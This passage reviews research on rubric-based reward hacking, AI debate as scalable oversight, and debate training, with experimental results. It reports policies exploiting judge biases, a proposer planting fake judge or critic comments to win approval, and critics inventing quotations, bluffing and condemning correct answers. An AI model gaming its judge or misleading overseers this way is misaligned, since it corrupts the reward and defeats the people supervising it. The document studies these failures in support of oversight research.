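The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of them, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer had not stated. In the other 29%, it accepted something related but less precise, as with the sentence about comparable roads. The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but they were split among the three groups in nearly the same proportions.

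### When the rubric itself is the problem

A judge that applies a rubric correctly can still reward worse answers. On medical questions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three-model panel compare the original model with the policy trained using the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher than the original on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness.

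The likely reason is that 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% depended on the answer being correct or avoiding something undesirable. It is much harder to list every way an answer could mislead than to list what it should mention. After training, answers met 42.5% of the criteria for containing something, up from 27.6%, but slightly fewer of the criteria for correctness or avoidance. They were also longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar pattern in political conversations, where the most persuasive models made many claims and got more of them wrong.

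The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and the panel's overall preferences also come from LLM judges. Nobody has tested whether changing the balance of the criteria would solve the problem. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that a policy can satisfy a criterion that answers advise the user to see a doctor by attaching the same disclaimer to every answer.

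A judge's own tastes can also distort the reward while it applies a rubric. To study this under controlled conditions, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge an artificial bias:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 if the answer has the favoured feature

The feature was a set of words, a fixed format, a blessing, or praise for the answer itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. They recorded the rubric score separately, so they could see when the policy began to increase its bonus instead of improving its answers. Hacking occurred in six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset.

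| Training data | Favoured feature | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio early in training | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Health | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Health | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

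Training without the bonus gave benchmark scores of 33.3 for instructions and 47.4 for health, so every form of hacking reduced the policy's ability somewhat. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. Self-praise had a ratio of 0.53, meaning its odds were about half as high in successful answers. Features that already accompanied good answers were exploited sooner, probably because training reinforced them along with the answers' real strengths. This makes early hacking hard to notice, since the feature looks like a sign of quality at first.

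Self-praise took longest to appear but did the most damage. But on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers, the self-praising policy trained on instructions scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a bonus. A developer who relied on that benchmark would have chosen the hacked policy.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for hacking in the training records. It compares answers from early and late in training, guesses what the policy is exploiting and searches for the step at which this began. It had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores but not the separate bonus. Across the six runs, its best version's estimate of the starting step was off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step separately failed to detect three of the six cases. The artificial biases were simple and came one at a time, so real ones may be harder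 to find.

Two recent methods are meant to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes removing a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that a stock phrase aimed at one criterion is not always rewarded, but this does not add the missing penalties for false statements. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes giving priority to criteria that a program can check and showing the judge only the material needed to assess each of the others. In the speed-limit example, a judge checking the quotation would see the quotation and the council's report, but not the confident paragraph around the quotation.

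## Whether judges reach the truth more often when they hear both sides

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic gave its own assessment and gained nothing by finding a flaw. In debate, only one side can win, so each has an incentive to look for mistakes in the other's case. A debater that invents a quotation risks being caught, because its opponent also has the article and benefits from exposing it.

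### The argument for debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, base debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". For this to hold, the opponent must be able to find the weak point in a false claim, and the judge must recognise it once the opponent points it out, even if the judge could not have found it alone.

Irving and colleagues describe a game about a photograph that only the debaters can see. One debater truthfully says it shows a cat, and the other says it shows a dog. The honest debater points to a small rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. The liar answers that it is a blade of grass. But a blade of grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle, so the liar needs another lie to explain why it doesn't. Eventually the two disagree about the colour of a single pixel, and the honest debater reveals it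 to the judge. The researchers played this game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie.

A debater is more likely to find the weak point in an opponent's argument if the two are equally capable, which is a reason to use the same model for both sides. Equal ability may not be enough, because a long argument can hide an error that neither debater can find (this is called an "obfuscated argument").

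Persuasiveness mainly threatens the assumption about the judge. People tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe, and the outcome of a debate may depend on a point the judge is wrong about. Irving and colleagues also acknowledge that training models to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. They reply that models trained without an opponent can also learn to exploit their reward.

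In the ideal case, the judge's final task is so simple that rhetoric can't sway the decision. Suppose a debater claims that there are 80,000 prime numbers below one million, when there are 78,498. The debater must say how many primes lie in each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 80,000, so at least one is false, and the opponent picks a false one. The debater then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

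Irving and colleagues show that perfect play in games like this can settle any question in PSPACE, a very large class of problems, even if the judge can only do quick calculations. They present the result as an analogy, because people are not algorithms and most disputes do not split so neatly.

Their one experiment used handwritten digits and a small image classifier as the judge. Two programs argued for different digits by taking turns revealing pixels, six in total. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the programs chose the pixels, it picked the honest program's digit 88.9% of the time. The dishonest program could reveal misleading pixels but could not alter them, and it had to name its digit in advance. When it could change its claim during the game, the honest program's success rate fell to 74.4%.

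### When rhetoric cancels out

A simple model shows what an opponent changes. Suppose the judge picks the correct side with probability

Φ(truth advantage / noise)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The truth advantage is the correct side's lead in persuasiveness, and the noise covers everything else that varies from one verdict to the next. With an advantage of 0.5 and noise of 1, the judge is right 69% of the time. If both debaters become more persuasive by the same amount, the difference between them stays at 0.5 and so does the judge's accuracy. If only the wrong side gains 1 unit, the difference becomes −0.5 and accuracy falls to 31%.

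In consultancy, the consultant has no opponent whose gains in persuasiveness could cancel their own. Suppose arguments for wrong answers have an average strength of −0.5, and the judge accepts any argument that seems stronger than 0. With noise of 1, the judge accepts 31% of wrong answers. A consultant who is 1 unit more persuasive raises that share to 69%. If arguments for correct answers had an average strength of 0, the same change raises their acceptance from 50% to 84%. When consultants argue for right and wrong answers equally often, the judge's overall accuracy falls from 60% to 57%, and it approaches 50% as consultants become able to convince the judge of anything.

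Cancellation keeps accuracy from falling but doesn't raise it. Accuracy rises with the debaters' skill only if that skill increases the truth advantage, for instance because more skilled debaters find more of the relevant evidence. Increasing the advantage from 0.5 to 1 would raise accuracy to 84%. If better debaters instead make the dispute harder to follow, so that the noise doubles while the advantage stays at 0.5, accuracy drops to 60%.

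### Questions about a text the judge cannot read

Researchers cannot easily test debate between models that are far more capable than the judge. As a substitute, Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge lacks. Most early experiments did this with QuALITY, the reading-comprehension questions that Wen and colleagues also used. The debaters read a story, but the judge sees only the question, two answers and whatever the debaters write.

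The first results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew the text wrote one convincing argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. Reading both did not make other people more accurate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), from the same group, added a round of counter-arguments, but judges were still about as accurate with the arguments as without them.

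In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result with longer exchanges between more skilled debaters, most of them from New York University's debating team. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop. The debaters could quote short passages, which the software highlighted to show the judge they were genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, although the debates were about a third shorter. Dishonest consultants fooled the judges 40% of the time.

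When GPT-4 did the arguing, judges were about as accurate in debates (78%) as in consultancies (80%). GPT-4 often repeated quotations. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it argued for a wrong answer (87%) than for a correct one (74%).

The team also looked for the causes of wrong verdicts. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had overlooked a clear argument. The team blamed rhetoric or style for only 8%. But there were only about 25 wrong verdicts, and a judge swayed by style may not realise it.

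Debate between AI models also worked when the models were stronger. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo argued both sides. At each turn it wrote 16 arguments and used the one that a model playing the judge rated most persuasive. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer.

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
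|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A program marked each quotation as verified or unverified, and this seems to have been essential. Khan and colleagues found that the LLM judge was less accurate when it saw only the debaters' arguments than when it saw both arguments and quotations, and most accurate when it saw only the quotations. The verified quotations therefore helped the correct side, while the arguments helped the wrong one. Without verification, a dishonest debater could make up a different story, and the judge could not tell which was real.

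Verification alone doesn't prevent selective quotation, but an opponent helps. In 74% of the consultancies that people got wrong, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a consultant defending a wrong answer. In the earlier example of the ten drug trials, an opponent could quote the seven that the answer leaves out.

### Questions the judge can see in full

Hiding the text from the judge guarantees that the debaters have something useful to tell it. To find out whether debate also helps when nothing is hidden, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested it on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, including mathematics, logic and science questions that the judge could read in full. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of different strength judged.

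Judges reached the right answer more often with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. But on tasks where the judge could see everything, debate was hardly better than letting the judge answer alone. It helped GPT-3.5 slightly and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with a debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. On tasks with a hidden text, judges did best when they could read that text.

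Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat, because the researchers make the consultant argue for a wrong answer half the time. A model that chooses its own answer is usually right more often than that. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the consultant, or one of the debaters, defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On the tasks with a hidden text, that answer was correct 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate with consultancy than with debate. But when the model had chosen a wrong answer, judges noticed much more often in debate.

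For training, rejecting wrong answers may matter more than overall accuracy. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 880 right. A judge who accepts every answer is right 88% of the time but rewards all 120 wrong answers. A second judge, who also hears an opponent, is right 80% of the time on both correct and wrong answers. This judge is less accurate overall and rejects 176 correct answers, but rewards only 24 wrong ones, so 97% of the rewarded answers are correct.

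### Judges who already hold a belief

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied judgements about COVID-19, a subject on which people disagree strongly, unlike the plot of an obscure science-fiction story, about which few people have an opinion. The study recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. They judged specific factual claims before and after questioning GPT-4o, which acted as either a consultant or two debaters. The models had reference sources and cited them.

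| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptics | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Among the sceptics, its lead over consultancy at the end was not statistically significant.

In the consultancy sessions, judges who started out wrong switched 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth. Judges who started out right switched 51% of the time when the consultant argued for a falsehood and nobody defended the correct answer. The truth therefore had an advantage, as it did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but a single consultant could still often mislead a judge. Among people with mainstream views, judges abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of all consultancies,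 compared with 8.6% of debates.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on less contentious beliefs in five experiments. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments. One was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or concerned only exploratory research. Participants chose between two statements, read a short debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The experiments used no hidden text and no tool to verify quotations.

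Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy experiment. The rise is statistically significant, but it somewhat overstates the benefit of debate. The debate group started below chance, so even random changes of mind would have moved it towards 50%. With roughly 100 people in each experiment, the final 57.6% is not clearly above chance. For a developer, the relevant difference is between the final figures, and accuracy was about 9 points higher with debate.

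In another of the experiments, participants read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same development. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% before the debate, but the increase could be due to chance.

LLM judges gained less. The table shows results for six judges that received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
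|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma are statistically significant. Carro and colleagues point out that most of these judges already had the relevant knowledge, so a debate could add little. But two fluent arguments were apparently enough to make a small model like Gemma give wrong answers to questions it could otherwise answer correctly.

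The researchers also used prompts to give LLM judges a false belief for debate to correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% before debate to 20.2% after, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The prompts told the judge to stay in character but to change its mind if the reasons were strong enough, so the results may partly reflect which instruction each model followed.

Rahman and colleagues, whose debaters could cite sources, got much better results from LLM judges. Judges given human-like profiles, including views on COVID-19, were right 78.5% of the time after a debate. Judges without profiles were right 69.8% of the time, about as often as people.

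### Juries and voting

Irving and colleagues suggested majority voting as one remedy for biased judges. In the two-sided model, voting averages out noise that differs from judge to judge, so it strengthens whichever side has the advantage. If each judge is independently right 69% of the time, a majority of three is right 77% of the time and a majority of seven 86%. But if the wrong side has the more persuasive case and each judge is right only 31% of the time, a majority of three is right 23% of the time and a majority of seven 14%.

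People who judged debates about the hidden stories were right 88% of the time. Khan and colleagues raised this to between 95% and 98% by combining up to six human verdicts on the same question and giving more weight to confident judges. When they combined several verdicts from GPT-4 Turbo, accuracy rose by about 4 points in debate and fell slightly in consultancy.

Carro and colleagues also found that human accuracy was highest with voting. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it in groups that voted, and from 45.8% to 65.3% in groups that weighted votes by confidence. Discussing the debate with each other did not make people more accurate, as they scored 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

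Voting did not significantly improve the accuracy of LLM judges, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Most of the panels were made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some with a true background belief and some with a false one. Forcing panels to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

When these judges discussed a case, the wrong position sometimes seemed more persuasive. In panels of three, judges who alone held the correct answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while judges who alone held a wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. The judges with the correct answer had been more confident beforehand. In panels of seven, minority judges gave up correct answers 16.5% of the time and corrected wrong ones 8.6% of the time.

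This is suggestive evidence against the idea that lies are harder to defend, but it has other explanations. The false belief came from a prompt, and the model may have held on to it more firmly than to the true one. The difference was not statistically significant in an analysis that adjusted for confidence. It also reversed in panels that mixed models and personas. In mixed panels of seven, judges in the minority gave up correct answers 11.1% of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers varied models and personas together, so it is unknown which caused the reversal.

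### When persuasive skill tracks the truth

Persuasive skill helps a judge when both sides have it and it consists largely of finding evidence that the judge can check. In the best example, Khan and colleagues held a tournament between 20 debaters, which they built from four language models and strengthened to different degrees. The debaters that won most often also had the largest advantage when they argued for the correct answer. When copies of the same debater then argued against each other on new questions, judges were more accurate with the more persuasive debaters. With consultants, however, judges became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive.

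In terms of the two-sided model, skill increased the truth advantage rather than merely cancelling out. The debaters' use of quotations may explain this. Stronger debaters quoted more genuine passages, and longer ones, while weaker debaters more often quoted text that did not exist. The strongest debaters were also the more capable models, so the tournament cannot separate the effect of persuasiveness from that of understanding the story.

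On a wider range of tasks, Kenton and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made the judge only slightly more accurate. On questions the judge could see in full, they found no clear trend. Choosing the most persuasive of four arguments made Gemini 1.5 Pro win more debates but did not make the judge noticeably more accurate, as one would expect if both sides gained equally.

Both teams used models already trained to be honest, which may have weakened the side that had to lie. A model without that training might argue equally well for either answer, and the advantage of arguing for the correct one would then be smaller. The debaters had also not been trained to debate, and such training could make them persuasive in new ways.

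Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when only one side uses more rhetoric. They generated debates about four detective stories, in which one debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Then they rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or exploit first impressions. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus for identifying the culprit.

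The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. Near an even split, this is about 0.2 units in the two-sided model, much less than the one unit in the earlier example. An effect of this size would matter little where the truth advantage is large, as it was with verified quotations, but it could decide a close debate. The estimates for the four kinds of rewriting ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant on its own.

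The experiment may overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one LLM judge. Some rewrites also changed content as well as style. For example, the longer speeches added a supporting reason.

Liu and colleagues report a larger effect of speaking order. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story had a fixed speaking order, so the two stories in which the correct side went first may have been easier.

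Only 30% of the participants could say which side had used the rhetorical technique. Of those who could, 48% chose that side, compared with 63% of the others. Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This is a correlation, and some stories may have had clearer physical evidence than others, but it is consistent with the experiment in which an LLM judge did best with quotations alone.

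## What debaters learn when the verdict is their reward

The debaters in those experiments argued with the skill they already had. Debate training uses the judge's verdict as a reward, so the debaters learn whatever wins. They could become better at finding real mistakes or at fooling the judge.

### The training loop

In recent experiments, a proposer answers a question and a critic attacks the answer. The judge, a weaker model that stays fixed during training, decides whether the answer is correct without seeing an answer key. One model usually plays both proposer and critic under different prompts, so it trains against itself.

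In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran the judge eight times on each debate. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the proposer, the proposer got a reward of 0.75 and the critic got 0.25. The two rewards always added up to 1, so one side could gain only at the other's expense.

Each training step improves one randomly chosen turn. If that turn is the critique, the model writes several critiques of the same answer, and the ones that lose the proposer the most votes become more likely. If it is the answer, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and the answers that keep the most votes after each receives a critique become more likely.

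After training, the developer keeps only the proposer's first answer from the debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the same experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a "highly motivated defense attorney" who argues a case regardless of guilt. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the proposer's answers improve.

The proposer's correctness, the judge's accuracy and the honesty of each turn can therefore change in different directions. Suppose 70 of a proposer's 100 answers are correct. The judge at first accepts 63 of the correct answers and 15 of the wrong ones, so 78% of its verdicts are right. The critic then learns to call every answer wrong, which is false for 70 of them, and the judge accepts only 28 correct answers and 3 wrong ones. The judge's accuracy falls to 55%, but it still accepts 40% of correct answers and only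 10% of wrong ones. Training should therefore make the proposer more accurate, according to the threshold that Rad and colleagues derived for pass-or-fail graders.

### Debaters with assigned answers

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) gave the first evidence that training models to win debates can help a judge. They had small Llama 3 models debate QuALITY questions about stories that only the debaters could read. They assigned the correct answer to one debater and a wrong answer to the other, and each debater's reward was the judge's confidence in its side.

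The researchers trained GPT-4 Turbo on human verdicts and used it as the judge. The standard version would have been too easy to exploit, because it agreed with a consultant 72% of the time even before the consultant was trained to persuade.

Training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves from 31% to 67%. When copies of the fully trained model debated each other, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate than with the untrained debaters. Training also made consultants more persuasive, and the judge accepted about 50% of their arguments, up from 36%, but did not become more accurate.

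After training, debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words. Consultants instead became repetitive, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. The debaters' skills also carried over better to a different judge. The correlation between win rates with the training judge and with an ordinary GPT-4o was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. Some of what the consultants learned apparently worked only on the training judge.

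The debaters' replies to each other contributed little. Across all stages of training, the judge was right in 77% of debates, compared with 75% of the time when it read two consultants who hadn't seen each other's cases. The judge was as accurate in debates with one speech per side, which left no room for replies, as in those with two. Most of the benefit seems to have come from seeing evidence for both answers.

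The experiment could not test whether debate training makes a model choose correct answers more often, because the researchers assigned the answers instead of letting the proposer choose its own.

### A critic that gains from every rejection

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with another experiment from 2026 in which the proposer did choose. Its policy was Qwen3-30B-A3B, its main judge the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and its questions harder problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. The critic spoke once in the short format, while in the long format the proposer then replied and the critic spoke again.

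The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in both formats. With the Llama judge, it ended higher than when the judge rewarded the proposer without a critic, but lower than when the reward came from an answer key. Each condition had only one training run, so chance could explain some of the differences.

In the long format, however, the judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to attack every answer in harsh, emotional language, such as by complaining that a correct solution was not a complete proof. It also learned to call the answer correct in its first speech and condemn it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. Carro and colleagues also cite the experiment as a case in which accuracy rose while debaters learned to hack the judge.

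The reward encourages these spurious critiques because the critic gains whenever the judge rejects an answer, even a correct one. Suppose the judge accepts a correct answer 90% of the time when the critic honestly agrees with it. The critic's average reward is then 0.1. If a false objection lowers the acceptance rate to 40%, the average reward rises to 0.6. The problem can get worse as the proposer improves. Once 90% of its answers are correct, nine out of ten attacks are on correct answers, so the critic gets far more practice at discrediting good answers than at exposing bad ones.

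Speaking last makes false objections more effective, because the judge decides without hearing a reply. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out another advantage, which the critic has even when it speaks only once. It can adapt its attack to the answer, while the proposer has to write an answer that will survive attacks it has not seen.

### Debate training on harder mathematics

Kenton and colleagues trained a stronger policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The policy's accuracy started slightly below the judge's but soon surpassed it. The main experiment used the short format with one critique, and a control condition had no critic. Only the RLVR condition used the answer key for training.

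| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key (RLVR) | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The improvement of 2 percentage points is small and comes from four debate runs and three runs with the judge alone. There was only one run with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate reached the higher peak, but they acknowledge this is overconfident. The calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent evidence.

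The difference after the peak matters more. Accuracy stayed near its peak for the rest of training with debate, but with the judge alone it declined while the reward kept rising. A developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks, so with the judge alone they would probably train for too long and end up with a worse model.

To measure how well the judge's verdicts tracked correctness, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

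MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP count the correct and wrong answers the judge accepts, and TN and FN count the wrong and correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0.

Damage to a judge can show up more clearly in the coefficient than in its accuracy. In the earlier example, the judge accepted 63 of 70 correct answers and 15 of 30 wrong ones, which gives a coefficient of 0.44. If the proposer learns to fool the judge into accepting 69 correct answers and 27 wrong ones, accuracy falls only from 78% to 72%, but the coefficient falls to 0.20. The coefficient also falls, to 0.30, if a critic fools the judge into accepting only 28 correct answers and 3 wrong ones.

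With the judge alone, the coefficient declined steadily during training. With debate, it stayed stable for much longer.

### What the proposer and critic learned

Without a critic, the proposer learned to write comments that appeared to come from the judge or from an opponent. About 90% of its answers contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

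In one problem, a boss gives a secretary nine letters during the day, placing each on top of a pile, and the secretary always types the top letter. At lunch, a colleague learns only that letter 8 is finished. The problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer answered 128, reasoning that each of the first seven letters may or may not remain and assuming that letter 9 would always arrive next and be typed first. But letter 9 may already be finished, or may arrive later in the afternoon, so the correct answer is 704. The solution included the remark "Bob can't find flaws", although Bob, the critic in the debate prompts, took no part. The judge repeated the faulty argument and accepted the answer.

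When a critic took part, the proposer did not develop these tricks, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic often correctly pointed out skipped steps. In one problem, the proposer derived a minimum for an expression by assuming that a certain sum could equal about 3.62. The critic objected that no three positive numbers met the conditions when the sum had that value. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed and rejected the answer.

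The critic also learned to quibble, for instance by asking whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Such objections sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. Early in training, the critic often conceded that an answer was correct. By the end it rarely did, even when prompted to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. A critic prompted to argue against every answer ended up behaving the same way.

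Kenton and colleagues also tried to improve the critic by training it with the answer key while keeping the proposer fixed. The critic learned to classify answers reasonably well when they rewarded it for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have given too noisy a signal, or may have rarely changed its verdict. Either way, a critic that can recognise a mistake may still have difficulty convincing a weaker judge of it.

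### A weaker judge and a right of reply

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, the critic relied mainly on bluffs. It invented quotations from the proposer's solution, although an opponent in a debate is supposed to expose such inventions. It also falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and used bold text and capitals. The judge often believed the critic.

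The judge's verdicts tracked correctness best when the debate ended with the proposer's reply to the critique, less well when it ended with the critique, and worst with no critic. With the reply, the proposer was nearly as accurate as it was with the stronger judge and a single critique. In preliminary tests with the stronger judge, adding a reply made no difference.

In its replies, the proposer also used capitals, bold text and accusations against the critic. Kenton and colleagues call the result only tentatively encouraging, because the verdicts and first answers improved but the later turns became more manipulative.

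The researchers separated these outcomes further by telling the proposer to give convincing but wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower, but its peak during training was about as high as usual, presumably because solving the problem was still the easiest way to win. They then told the critic to mislead the weakened judge too. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge's verdicts got worse, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debate. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because a model can probably abandon a prompt more easily than a harmful tendency learned in training.

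### Why the critiques had to be short

Debate did not prevent judge hacking until the researchers limited how much the critic could write. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic began writing much longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the proposer's accuracy collapsed.

Each run of the main experiment limited the critique to 50, 100 or 150 words, and the critic lost reward in proportion to any excess. Its private reasoning had no limit, so it could still work through the problem first. The proposer's accuracy was similar at all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate.

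A word limit also restricts useful criticism. Explaining a missing case in a proof may take more than 150 words, especially if the judge could not have found it alone. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters. Their positive result therefore applies to a debate whose rules they had adjusted until it worked. They could check those adjustments against an answer key, which developers will not have for the tasks where debate is most needed.

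### Comparing answers and breaking them into steps

Kenton and colleagues also tried two less compute-intensive changes to training without a critic. In one, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem and chose the better one, as in ordinary preference training. The researchers hoped that a correct solution would make the mistake in a wrong one easier to see. But the policy learned to hack the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. When both solutions are right or both are wrong, the judge still has to choose one on some other basis.

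The other change required the proposer to write short, numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary training with the judge, then fell quickly. The researchers suspect that the format took some of the model's capacity away from solving the problem.

### Why tricks spread to new problems

Skill at convincing a judge seems to generalise to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. When the reward came from the answer key, the policy earned much more on its training problems than on new ones. This gap was smaller when the reward came from a judge, and the difference between the two gaps grew when the researchers used only 20% of the training problems.

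Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar errors on many questions, while each mathematical problem may need its own method. For example, falsely claiming that an opponent agrees works as well in geometry as in algebra. If they are right, a small number of exploitable questions could teach a policy a trick it then uses everywhere.

### Whether the critic needs training

Debate training takes a lot of compute and is hard to keep stable. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's answers, so accuracy took longer to peak. A developer could save much of this effort by keeping the critic fixed.

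Arcadia Alignment examined this option using best-of-n selection instead of training. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, at a cost of about $500 per question. This let the researchers choose how strongly to select on each side. They optimised the critic by picking the critique that lowered the judge's score the most, and the proposer by picking the solution that kept the highest score after criticism.

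Suppose a judge scores solution A at 0.9 and solution B at 0.7 before any critiques. After the strongest critique of each, A's score falls to 0.2 and B's to 0.6. The judge would therefore pick A without the critiques and B with them.

On programming questions from LiveCodeBench, where selection by the judge alone had lowered accuracy, adding an ordinary critic raised it again, and adding a reply raised it further. On formal proofs in Lean, a critic also reduced judge hacking, but a reply lowered accuracy. Giving the proposer extra thinking tokens to match the length of the debate did not produce the same gains on the programming questions or the visual puzzles, but it worked better than debate on the Lean proofs.

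Using the strongest of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one did not measurably change average accuracy in any of the three domains. The experiment could have missed a small benefit, because the estimates became noisier as selection grew stronger. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped much more than picking the harshest one. Part of the benefit of a critic may therefore come from extra opinions rather than from competition.

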